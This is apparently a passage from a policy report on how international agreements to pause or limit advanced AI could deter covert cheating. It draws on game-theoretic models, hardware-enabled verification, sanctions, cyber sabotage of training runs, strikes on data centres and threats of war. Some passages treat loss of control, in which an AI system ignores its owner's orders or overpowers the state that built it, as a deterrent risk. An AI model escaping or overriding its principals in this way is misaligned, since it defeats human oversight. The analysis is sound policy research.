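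Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, start from an equal agreement of this kind. They set the value of cooperation at 1 and the values of losing the race and of a catastrophe both at 0. The first state to defect wins the race with probability P(W|D), unless the race ends in catastrophe, which happens with probability P(doom). If winning is worth U(W), the agreement is stable when

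U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

They suggest that U(W) could reasonably be 1.5 and P(doom) 10%. Defecting would then be worthwhile only if a state put its chance of winning at 74% or more. That chance, P(W|D), depends partly on how quickly the other side detects the defection. If it notices at once, the race starts roughly level and P(W|D) is close to one half, but a long undetected head start could push it much higher.

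The result depends heavily on setting U(W) at 1.5, which Aarne and Petrie describe as a compromise. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their quantity would put U(W) between 2 and 10, depending on how much it expected to hold under the agreement, while a state content with its present position would put it near 1. With U(W) at 2, the 74% falls to 56%. Above about 2.2, it drops below 50%, so even a race that starts level beats the agreement. At that point even immediate detection would not deter cheating, because the cheater prefers the penalty to compliance. Aarne and Petrie admit that defection becomes extremely tempting when U(W) is 2 or more, and note that a risk of catastrophe of at least a third could compensate when it is 2.

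If the race were dangerous enough, the agreement would be stable however good the cheater's odds. The paper gives the required P(doom) as 1/U(W), but its own inequality gives 1 − 1/U(W). For a U(W) of 1.5, the corrected threshold is one third, not the two thirds in the paper, which makes the agreement easier to stabilise. For a U(W) of 10, the corrected threshold is 90%, while the paper's formula would give 10%.

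Gan's formulas and those of Aarne and Petrie give different results for very large prizes because they value compliance differently. In Gan's example, a complying country keeps half of whatever control is worth, so sole control is never worth more than twice that share. Aarne and Petrie hold the value of compliance at 1 while the value of winning rises. Which assumption is more realistic would depend on what the agreement offers. If it freezes the present balance and leaves everyone without advanced AI, its value won't rise with the stakes, and the threat of a race won't deter cheating when the prize is large enough. If it leads to a shared and safer transition to advanced AI, a complying country can expect part of the prize, so the value of compliance rises with the stakes.

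### How the agreement's design changes the cheater's head start

Aarne and Petrie study flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which would put a tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip. In a verification-based agreement, the processor would prove to other countries what the chip had been used for, and states would punish violations. In a ruleset-based agreement, the processor would stop the chip from running forbidden computations, and no state could change the rules alone.

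Aarne and Petrie think automatic enforcement would probably give the first defector a larger advantage than verification would. A state that had secretly learned to disable the automatic restrictions could remove them from its own chips and pull ahead, while its rivals' chips stayed restricted until the rivals found a way to do the same. Under a verification-based agreement, the injured side can use all its chips as soon as it learns of the violation. Suppose the first defector would win 60% of the time under verification and 80% under automatic enforcement. With Aarne and Petrie's values for U(W) and P(doom), defecting is worth 0.81 under verification and 1.08 under automatic enforcement, compared with 1 for complying, so the threat of a race deters cheating only under verification.

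If a verification-based agreement collapses, the ability to respond quickly could make the resulting race extremely fast and dangerous, because both sides hold large stocks of unrestricted chips and can immediately use them for methods the agreement had banned. Aarne and Petrie observe that this might make the agreement more stable, since the danger also deters the cheater, though it would make any failure of deterrence far worse.

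They make one important exception to their preference for verification. If a state could gain a decisive strategic advantage by breaking the rules at scale for a short time, the others would have no chance to respond, so rules enforced by hardware would be safer. With verification close to real time, the state would have to gain that advantage within perhaps a few hours, which they do not currently find plausible. That judgement assumes inspectors can see nearly all the chips, since a secret data centre with unregistered hardware could operate for months.

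### The cost to the punisher

In Gan's example, the injured country restarts the race because it gets 1.0 from racing and would get 0.6 from waiting, though 1.0 is less than half of what it had under the agreement. A more dangerous race hurts the cheater more but also makes the injured country more reluctant to restart it. As the risk of catastrophe in a contested race rises from 40% to 53%, the deterrence threshold falls from 32% to 27%. Beyond 53%, the injured country would rather wait, so its threat to race is no longer credible.

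This problem arises in Gan's game when it uses the catastrophe risks of the AI Futures Project scenario instead of the milder ones in the example. A race from the start of the pause then carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, against 2.3% for a full 36-month pause. The leader would rather let the follower break out than join such a race, so no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk of a race has fallen enough for the threat to work. At the original monitoring cost, an agreement is supportable only from then until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the leader is willing to restart racing from the first day, but cooperation avoids so little danger that the agreement is supportable for barely three days. The threat of a race seems to work only when the race is frightening, but not so frightening that nobody would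 enter it.

A more decisive prize probably makes the threat of a return to open racing less credible. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly raises the chance of victory. A government facing such a race would hesitate longer before restarting it, unless it thought that waiting meant certain subjugation. They also find that states compete less when they discover that they are far apart in capability. The injured side could restart a race between such states more easily, but the race would also hurt the cheater less.

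The same penalty also has to cover breaches of every size. Aarne and Petrie assume that the agreement collapses as soon as anyone detects any defection, though they concede that real violations would range from a refused inspection to a secret data centre running forbidden training. A government seems unlikely to reopen the race over a slightly oversized training run, so small violations would probably go unpunished. If governments did reopen the race over them, the agreement would provide none of the marginal deterrence that Stigler called for, because a small breach would bring the same penalty as a large one.

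### When the agreement would survive, or end anyway

After cheating is discovered, both countries may want to restore the agreement. In Gan's example each gets 2.5 from cooperation and 1.0 from the race, so both gain by forgiving the violation. A country that expects this is harder to deter. If it sees an even chance that the parties will restore the agreement on its old terms, its expected penalty halves to 0.75 and the deterrence threshold rises from 32% to 48%. If it puts the chance at 90%, the threshold is 82%, and if it is certain of forgiveness, only certain detection will deter it. Gan's model rules out this possibility by assuming that a country cannot stop an advance once it has begun, and the paper lists renegotiation among the matters it leaves out.

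The injured side could attach conditions to forgiveness. A cheater with these payoffs would accept any terms that left it better off than the race, so the injured side could demand concessions worth up to 1.5. A settlement that reduced the cheater's payoff by 1.0 would give a threshold of 41%, slightly worse than the threat of a race, but the injured government would have far less reason to avoid imposing it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the violator could temporarily accept more intrusive inspections and offer more transparency, partly to address the worry that one secret data centre means there may be others. They expect recovery to be possible only if the violation has not already created too large an advantage. A cheater discovered late would have a stronger bargaining position and might gain from the negotiation.

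The penalty is also smaller if a government thinks the agreement may end soon anyway. If it sees a 30% chance that the agreement will soon collapse into a race whatever it does, it values compliance at 2.05 instead of 2.5, and the deterrence threshold rises to 52%. Expecting the agreement to fail can therefore make failure more likely. Gan's shrinking window gives governments a reason to expect failure, since both sides can work out in advance roughly when monitoring will stop being worth its cost. The model treats each review of the agreement separately and does not cover how governments would act if they looked ahead to the last one.

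### Rewards for compliance

Raising the value of the agreement makes losing it a heavier penalty. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) uses a game-theoretic model of an idealised race between developers, not states. Its results suggest that fairly simple rewards and punishments among the competitors can make safe behaviour worthwhile where speed would otherwise win, provided these incentives are not used so freely that they suppress harmless innovation.

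How much a treaty's reward deters cheating depends on when a cheater loses it. Suppose a country in Gan's example receives a benefit worth 0.35, half the size of the prize. If the country receives it only while it actually complies, the benefit reduces the prize and increases the penalty, and the deterrence threshold falls from 32% to 16%. If a cheater keeps the benefit until it is caught, the prize is unchanged and the threshold falls only to 27%. If nobody can take the benefit back, the threshold doesn't change. The benefit might persuade the country to sign, but it gives the country no reason to comply afterward.

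Joint safety research comes close to the most useful kind of reward. Gan considers a term that commits the follower to match the leader's safety work while both comply. In the simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. The same cut in the example raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. The deterrence threshold falls to about 27%, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. No one has to withdraw this benefit, because a country that breaks out also loses the safer joint pause. However, Gan assumes that the follower drops the matched research after a breakout, and a country that had already learned how to make its systems safer would presumably keep using that knowledge.

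In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a bargain in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The laggard can still resume racing if the leader stops sharing. That makes the bargain possible even where a promise of money would fail, because nothing would make the leader keep paying once the laggard had fallen too far behind to threaten it. Neither side needs perfect monitoring.

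When the rewards of technological leadership are high, however, Stafford and Trager find that rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. Gan's model suggests why both limits might matter for frontier AI, since close rivals have little time to respond to a breakout and a country far behind cannot credibly threaten to race. If China is as close to the United States as McGuire believes, the greater concern could be that the gap is too small.

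Rivals have shared sensitive technology before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. It did so because safer Soviet weapons were in its own interest, and it attached no conditions, so the case is weak evidence that such gifts can deter cheating. A treaty would also have to choose technology that did not help a covert project. Access to computing services that the leader could cut off would be a better deterrent than designs, which the recipient would keep.

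The leading country may need a reward the most. At the values Aarne and Petrie suggest, a state with an 80% chance of winning the race values it at 1.08, slightly more than an equal agreement. It would sign if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17%, or if the laggard offered concessions worth an extra 8% of the agreement's value. Aarne and Petrie mention such concessions as a way to bring in a reluctant leader. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes offering countries further from the frontier access to AI resources and technology as a reason to join. These countries are unlikely to win a race, but some could supply a covert project with chips or host its data centres, and a benefit they could lose would give them a reason to refuse.

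## Threats of sanctions, sabotage and force, and whether they would be carried out

A government can restart a race on its own, but heavier penalties usually require both evidence that convinces other governments and leaders willing to risk lost trade or retaliation. In a 1961 article, the American strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked what happens after detection. He warned that even very probable detection will not deter a nation that expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

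Iklé thought the injured country might prefer to ignore a violation, because its leaders may care more about some promising long-term policy than about an evasion that has already happened. He also put little faith in world opinion, because the public forgets quickly and would need evidence that seemed authoritative and impartial. Forty years later, Roberts found that many American allies distrusted US evidence, partly because the Reagan administration had failed to back up its claims about Soviet chemical and biological weapons. A government can also call the evidence inconclusive to avoid joining in the punishment. Evidence of a covert AI project would be easy to dispute, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or run services for ordinary customers.

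Roberts also observed that states may do little about cheating that does not threaten them. Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, as did East Asian states in Iraq's. A bid for decisive strategic advantage would threaten everyone, so it ought to unite a wider coalition, but only among governments that believe AI could confer such an advantage. A government that doubted this would see little reason to punish a trading partner for having an oversized data centre.

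Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, distinguished between military measures that only restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement and measures that go further. In the 1961 article he argued that restoration is a weak deterrent, because a violator gains if undetected and is no worse off than without the agreement if caught. The threat to reopen the race is a threat of restoration, and it works in Gan's example only because both countries value the agreement well above the race. Iklé wrote that to deter more strongly, the injured side must show that it would accept a "double sacrifice" of a heavier defence burden and the risk of sharper military competition.

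### What each penalty would cost and when it would arrive

The deterrence threshold assumes that the other parties respond whenever they detect cheating in time. If they might not respond, a potential cheater would compare the threshold with the chance of timely detection multiplied by the chance of an effective response. With a prize of 100 and a penalty of 10, the threshold is 91%, so even perfect inspection would not deter a government that saw a 10% chance of no response.

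Economic sanctions are probably the easiest penalty to start, but they take the longest to do damage. The punisher also loses trade with the cheater, which makes sanctions hard to sustain. Iklé expected them to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and a government gambling on world dominance is presumably adventurous. Roberts is somewhat more hopeful, because states have learned to act together and to aim sanctions at particular companies. Sanctions under an AI agreement could likewise target a developer and its suppliers. But a covert project that needed only another year might finish before an embargo weakened the economy supporting it, so sanctions seem better suited to small or early violations.

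Cutting off exports of chips and chipmaking equipment acts more directly on the project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, judge the supply chains for the best AI hardware so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years. The punisher would lose sales, but its wider trade could continue. A cut-off would not affect chips already installed, so it would come in time only if others noticed the project before it had stockpiled enough.

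Cyber sabotage could work faster if the attackers had prepared access in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues describe insiders who tamper with training data and hackers who quietly degrade a training run or disrupt a data centre's cooling. These attacks cost little compared with the projects they damage. Training runs behave unpredictably even without interference, so some attacks could pass for ordinary faults. Secrecy reduces the diplomatic backlash against the attacker, but if nobody recognises a fault as sabotage, other governments learn nothing from it about the penalty for cheating.

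Missiles could hit data centres almost immediately if the attacker had found the right buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nobody can currently defend above-ground data centres from hypersonic missiles. Burying them could make construction take three to five times as long and push total spending into the several hundreds of billions. A strike would destroy very expensive equipment, but it would also be an open attack on another country's territory, so the attacker would have to expect retaliation.

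More severe penalties include general war and attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI) from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, includes among them a nuclear detonation high above the United States. Its electromagnetic pulse could wreck electronics across the country and set AI development back by years. Such a penalty could outweigh a very large prize, but a government that imposed it on a nuclear power might lose its own cities in retaliation.

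### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to threaten sabotage with or without an agreement, and call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that a rival's rush towards superintelligence endangers other states whether the rival loses control of the system or keeps control and uses it to dominate them. The other powers would therefore disable the project before it was finished, and a government that expected this would have little reason to start.

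The theory holds that AI superpowers are already in this position, because AI projects are easy to spy on and sabotage. It advises governments to make the standoff safer by agreeing on an escalation ladder running from espionage to open attack, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. It also advises them to put large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against nuclear missiles. Inspections would help governments avoid attacking data centres that only serve consumers.

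The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other after being attacked. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, objects that mutual assured destruction rests on a clear red line, a nuclear attack, and that MAIM doesn't work the same way. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that the two differ. Under MAIM, rivals threaten to stop a project before it succeeds, so deterrence doesn't depend on retaliation or on the victim knowing who carried out the sabotage. It is mostly deterrence by denial, with punishment added at the highest levels of escalation.

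Delaney divides the forecast into three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives about a 60% chance that it would carry out attacks that delay American development by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives about a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one researcher's judgements, but they suggest that a government thinking of cheating could reasonably doubt that sabotage would stop it.

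### Red lines and visibility

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of superintelligence, tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025). It concludes that the red lines are the weakest part. Hendrycks has suggested drawing a red line at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without human researchers. MIRI thinks this leaves little time to respond. A state could also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack, and a model built for ordinary programming would probably become better at AI research as well.

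Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between automated research and superintelligence. They add that deterrence can work even when thresholds are vague. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. If two governments misunderstand each other, early and limited sabotage can show where the threshold is.

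The reply is only partly convincing, because an attack that blacks out a country is a single event that everybody notices, while a laboratory can hand over its research to AI gradually. An agreement can address this by restricting things that inspectors can count. MIRI's own draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, bans training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations. It also bans clusters of chips outside monitored facilities that have more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A secret cluster of 100 H100s would break the rule regardless of what its owner planned to do with it.

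Even these limits might not stay useful for long. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 16 chips could do three years from now what takes 432 today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms, but inspectors would find compliance with that harder to check than the number of chips.

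A clear red line is of little use if nobody can tell when a rival has crossed it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that chips and data centres are imperfect guides to progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers in January 2025 with a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals. A breakthrough could also come faster than spies can report it, and many laboratories might contribute to it. Spying could also raise tensions, because information that reveals a rival's progress can help the spy catch up. Washington might therefore mistake a Chinese cloud-computing project for a bid for superintelligence and attack it, or miss an important new design.

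Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that inspections under MAIM would help. The first point is fair but doesn't show that threats of sabotage would deter anyone. MIRI calls the second point circular, because states would use the threat of sabotage to win inspections but would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A treaty avoids this problem if its parties accept inspectors when they sign. If a government later expelled the inspectors, its rivals would again be unsure what it was doing, although the treaty could treat the expulsion itself as a violation.

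### Damage that a project can repair

MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a project down. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but did not stop them. MIRI acknowledges that the sample of exercises is small.

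Researchers at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that if sabotage destroys only the forbidden project, a cheater loses about as much by giving the project up voluntarily as by being attacked. This is the same problem Iklé saw with restoration, because a caught cheater loses hardly anything it would have kept by complying.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat still puts a determined government at a disadvantage. The government would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. Fortifying data centres and refusing to negotiate would also reveal its intentions, giving its rivals better grounds for stronger action.

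Costs of this kind affect how likely sabotage must be to work in order to deter a project. Suppose a project costs K whether or not it succeeds, and sabotage has a chance d of stopping it. Starting the project is worthwhile only if (1 − d)sG is greater than K, where s is its chance of success without sabotage and G is the value of the prize. With a prize of 100, a 10% chance of success and a cost of 2, sabotage must have at least an 80% chance of working to deter the project. If protective measures raise the cost to 5, a 50% chance is enough. But the same measures presumably make sabotage less likely to work, so their net effect on deterrence is uncertain.

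Delaying a project may help the injured country even if the project survives. In Gan's example, that country has at most 12 months to respond to a breakout, so a six-month setback would give it much more time to catch up. But MIRI is right that a delay alone may not deter a government that expects to dominate the world once its project is finished.

### Escalation

If sabotage cannot reliably stop a project, rivals might threaten other targets instead. MIRI warns that this would turn MAIM from denial into punishment, with a much greater risk of war. Delaney expects China to fear fierce American retaliation, especially for strikes on US soil. AI data centres also support the economy and the armed forces, so the victim might mistake a strike on them for a broader attack.

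Hendrycks and Khoja regard the bid for dominance as the aggressive act and sabotage as self-defence. They expect attitudes to change as governments understand the danger, and point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. The self-defence argument may help an attacker justify itself, but it does little to reduce the risk of retaliation. A government whose data centres are attacked is unlikely to accept the attacker's account of who started it, especially if it was complying with the agreement and the attacker's intelligence was wrong.

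The escalation ladder is a better answer. Delaney argues that China would probably begin with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before any missile strike. He also thinks the United States would be more likely to back down if China limited its own AI development. An agreement would help because the punisher would already be under the same limits. The punisher could offer to stop the attacks as soon as the cheater returned to compliance, and the cheater would have less reason to see them as cover for the punisher's own bid for decisive advantage.

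### When several governments must agree

A coalition can impose heavier sanctions than one country, but its members first have to agree. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) models four states that vote on whether to retaliate against an attack. The attacker faces the same deterrence threshold as a cheater, so the model also fits a coalition deciding whether to punish a treaty violation.

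In one of Aambø's cases, each member has an 85% chance of voting to respond to a real attack and a 5% chance of voting to respond to a false alarm. The table shows the results for several voting rules, assuming the coalition detects every violation in time (calculated for this report using Aambø's formula).

| Votes needed | Response to a real violation | Response to a false alarm | Penalty needed, as a share of the prize |
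|---|---|---|---|
| One country decides alone | 85% | 5% | 18% |
| Two of four | 99% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Three of four | 89% | 0.05% | 12% |
| All four | 52% | under 0.001% | 92% |

Requiring unanimity makes the threat much weaker. To deter cheating, the coalition would need a penalty almost as large as the prize, about five times what a single decision-maker with the same resolve would need. If each member had only a 60% chance of voting to respond, all four would agree 13% of the time, and the penalty would have to be nearly seven times the prize.

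But collective decisions don't always weaken a threat. When two votes are enough to trigger a response, the coalition responds more reliably than a single country and makes fewer mistakes. Across 13 combinations of resolve and false alarms, Aambø finds that such a coalition responds on average to about 92% of real attacks and about 12% of false alarms.

These results depend on members voting independently and honestly. If all four rely on the same disputed intelligence, they will tend to accept or reject it together. If they always vote alike, every rule in the table gives the same 85% chance of a response. Members may also vote against sanctions hoping that others will bear the burden, and a low voting threshold cannot fix this if hardly any members want to act.

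MIRI's draft puts the agreement under an executive council whose first members are the United States and China. If a response needed the consent of both, either could block action against itself. The two could still punish a third country together, so the council looks more useful against smaller states than against the two powers most able to seek decisive strategic advantage. If one of them cheated, the other would probably have to act alone or with its allies.

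### Adding a cost or removing the gain

The enforcement terms in MIRI's draft mostly punish cheating or try to stop it after discovery. If diplomacy and sanctions fail, countries may use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the development of superintelligence, wording broad enough to cover destroying AI infrastructure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had proposed in *TIME* in 2023 that members of such an agreement be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

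The draft lets existing chips keep running so that people can go on using today's AI. It concedes that a country that openly abandoned the agreement might then build superintelligence quickly, leaving others little time to intervene. If the parties instead dismantled existing chips and the industry that makes them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. That would give even slow sanctions time to work, but people would lose today's AI services.

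In Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario of July 2026, each side would place its new computing capacity near the other's territory, so that the capacity is destroyed if the deal fails. A government that openly broke the deal would lose the data centres it had built under it, and would have to seek dominance with its older chips and whatever it had hidden.

This reduces the prize instead of adding to the penalty. In the earlier example, a prize of 100 and a penalty of 10 gave a threshold of 91%. Raising the penalty to 100 would lower the threshold to 50%, but other states might be unable or unwilling to impose that much. Cutting the prize to 10 would also lower it to 50%. It would make the response more credible too, because the injured side can destroy capacity near its own borders without striking deep inside a nuclear power.

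Plan A's arrangement does nothing directly about a secret data centre that stays hidden, but it limits what the owner could add to it after a breakout. Since both sides would lose their new capacity, the race that followed would start with fewer chips and might be slower than the one Aarne and Petrie fear. A slower race is a milder penalty, which takes away some of the arrangement's benefit. A government that wrongly concluded that the deal had failed could also destroy a large investment and the agreement with it.

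### War with a nuclear power

War, unlike sanctions, would be a severe enough penalty to outweigh most prizes, but the threat of it is harder to believe. A cheater may doubt that anyone would risk a nuclear exchange over a data centre. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back, even though China did not yet have a bomb.

Suppose the injured government thinks nuclear war would be twice as bad as permanent subordination, and that a strike has an 80% chance of stopping the covert project. If it thinks the project, left alone, has a 10% chance of leading to subordination, a strike makes sense only if the risk of it starting a nuclear war is below 4%. At 90%, the government could accept a risk of up to 36%. The threat therefore becomes more believable as the project approaches success, but by then little time remains to carry it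 out.

Some governments would have stronger reasons to act than others. Delaney argues that most countries put their sovereignty first, and that China would not trust American promises to respect it. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models. A country that expected to catch up within months would have less reason to fight. Delaney also points out that, even apart from the risk of nuclear retaliation, the United States might lose valuable trade by subduing China, so Chinese leaders could doubt that a decisive American advantage would lead to their subordination.

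A threat of war can deter cheating even if the threat is unlikely to be carried out. Suppose the cheater would lose as much from defeat in a war as it would gain from dominance, and its project has a 10% chance of success. A 9% chance of such a war is then enough to deter it. If the other side has a 50% chance of detecting the cheating in time, it needs only an 18% chance of going to war once it does. Deterring a cheater certain of success takes a 50% chance of war, so at the same detection rate even guaranteed retaliation would barely deter it. Its rivals would have the most reason to fight in that case, but only if they also expected the project to succeed. The threat is therefore weakest against a government that privately rates its chances high while its rivals still think the project will fail.

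## Models in which the covert project may itself end in catastrophe

Sanctions, sabotage and war all require another government to find the covert project and act against it, but loss of control could hurt a cheater even if nobody ever finds the project. If the AI system ignores its owner's orders, the owner gains no power over rivals and may lose far more than it hoped to gain.

Let r be the chance that a completed project ends in loss of control, and X what the cheater would then lose compared with complying. A project that escapes detection is worth (1 − r)G − rX instead of G. The risk of losing the prize has little effect by itself. With a prize of 100, a penalty of 10 and a 15% risk, the deterrence threshold falls only from 91% to 89% if X is zero. If X is 500, the undetected project is worth 10 and the threshold falls to 50%. If X is above about 567, the government has no reason to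 cheat even if it is sure to escape detection. The deterrent's strength therefore depends on how likely and how bad leaders think a catastrophe would be.

### From a race to the precipice to the Manhattan trap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) is an early formal model of the danger. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e measures enmity.

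When the teams know each other's capabilities, the risk of disaster can stop the laggard from competing. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3, enmity is at its maximum of 1, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3. To overtake, the laggard would have to cut its safety to 0, which makes disaster certain, so it gives up. The leader then wins the race, but there is a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity is only 0.5, the laggard gets some benefit from the leader's success, and the leader can raise its safety to 0.6 without tempting the laggard to compete.

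At maximum enmity, a rival's victory and a disaster are both worth 0 to a team, so a team that expects to lose will accept any risk short of certain disaster for a chance of winning. A government that regarded a rival's dominance as the end of its country would reason the same way, and the danger of its own project would hardly deter it.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also give reasons against it. Advocates of an American race assume that the first state with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put their survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument, but point out that a system able to overpower a nuclear rival's armed forces could also overpower those of the state that built it. The advantage would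 probably be decisive only if progress came suddenly, because rivals could otherwise keep pace or intervene. But sudden progress would leave little time to learn how to control the system, and a race would also push states to spend less on this work.

Even a system that stayed under control could threaten the state that owned it, because the few people directing it might use it to seize power at home. Officials who did not expect to be among those few would have a personal reason to hesitate before approving a covert project.

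Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint as long as the other shows it too. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. The prize for cheating is negative here, because even an undetected cheater would fall from 10 to 2. With these payoffs, a state should comply if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will (this report's arithmetic). Katzke and Futerman therefore think that verification need not be close to perfect, and they doubt that a treaty would need strong enforcement.

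Those payoffs were chosen to illustrate a trust dilemma, so they are not evidence that states are actually in one. Another example in the paper shows how a state could rationally race. American leaders are about to build superintelligence and see a 10% chance of losing control of it. If they hold back, they see a 20% chance that China will build it, which they consider as bad as losing control, so they go ahead. Leaders like these cheat when trusting the rival looks more dangerous than their own project. Inspections could keep them in an agreement by lowering their estimate of the chance that China will build superintelligence from 20% to below 10%. If they saw only a 1% risk in their own project, inspections would have to lower that estimate to below 1%.

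### How bad a catastrophe must look

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a catastrophe must seem before a state would rather pause. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely.

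The model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and four main variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, measures the frontrunner's lead in computing power, research and other resources.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe winner gets 1 and a safe loser gets 1 − W, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, falls on both states and may exceed 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects doubt about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take to build.

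Each state either pauses or races. If both make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), so a lead (Δ) counts for less when uncertainty (σ) is high. A state that races against a pausing rival improves its odds, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Pausing carries no such risk, and a state that pauses can still win, so the model's pause is closer to slow, careful development than to a permanent ban.

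Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. Median estimates of the risk of human extinction are often around 5%. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes that bad, and in an earlier survey the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. The 15% is a judgement that falls between these answers and does not come directly from any of the surveys.

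The model has four possible outcomes. Both states race if they fear defeat more than catastrophe, and both pause if catastrophe looks bad enough. Between these two cases there may be a trust problem, in which each state pauses only if it expects the other to. In the fourth outcome, only the laggard races, because the frontrunner is frightened enough to pause regardless while the laggard sees a chance to overtake. The table shows which values of C produce each outcome when the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. The values are this report's calculations from the paper's formulas.

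| Capability gap | Frontrunner's chance if both pause | Both race | Trust problem | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | C below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

On this scale, a safe victory is worth 1 and complete subordination 0, so a value of 1.6 means that catastrophe is 1.6 times as far below subordination as victory is above it. Less decisive victories make restraint easier. Between equal states, lowering W to 0.7 reduces the 1.6 to 0.8 and the 8.9 to 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty instead reduces them to 0.8 and 2.2.

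States in this model choose openly and only once. No state can hide a project, inspect a rival or respond to a discovery, so the model does not cover secret cheating. But it compares racing with pausing when the rival pauses, which indicates what an undetectable violation would be worth. If the states are equals, a government that puts C above 1.6 would not cheat even if it expected to escape detection.

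Adding detection links the model to the deterrence threshold. If timely detection turns the breakout into an open race between equals, the threshold is 72% when a catastrophe is no worse than subordination (C = 0), 47% when C is 0.5 and 24% when C is 1 (this report's arithmetic).

Fear of catastrophe does much less to keep a state out of a race that its rival has already started. A state that paused would still face the danger from its rival's project, so C must reach 8.9 before equally matched states will pause unilaterally. When only the laggard races, the penalty is no longer credible because the frontrunner is too afraid of catastrophe to respond to the cheating. The same happens in Gan's model when a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe.

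### The threshold without the danger

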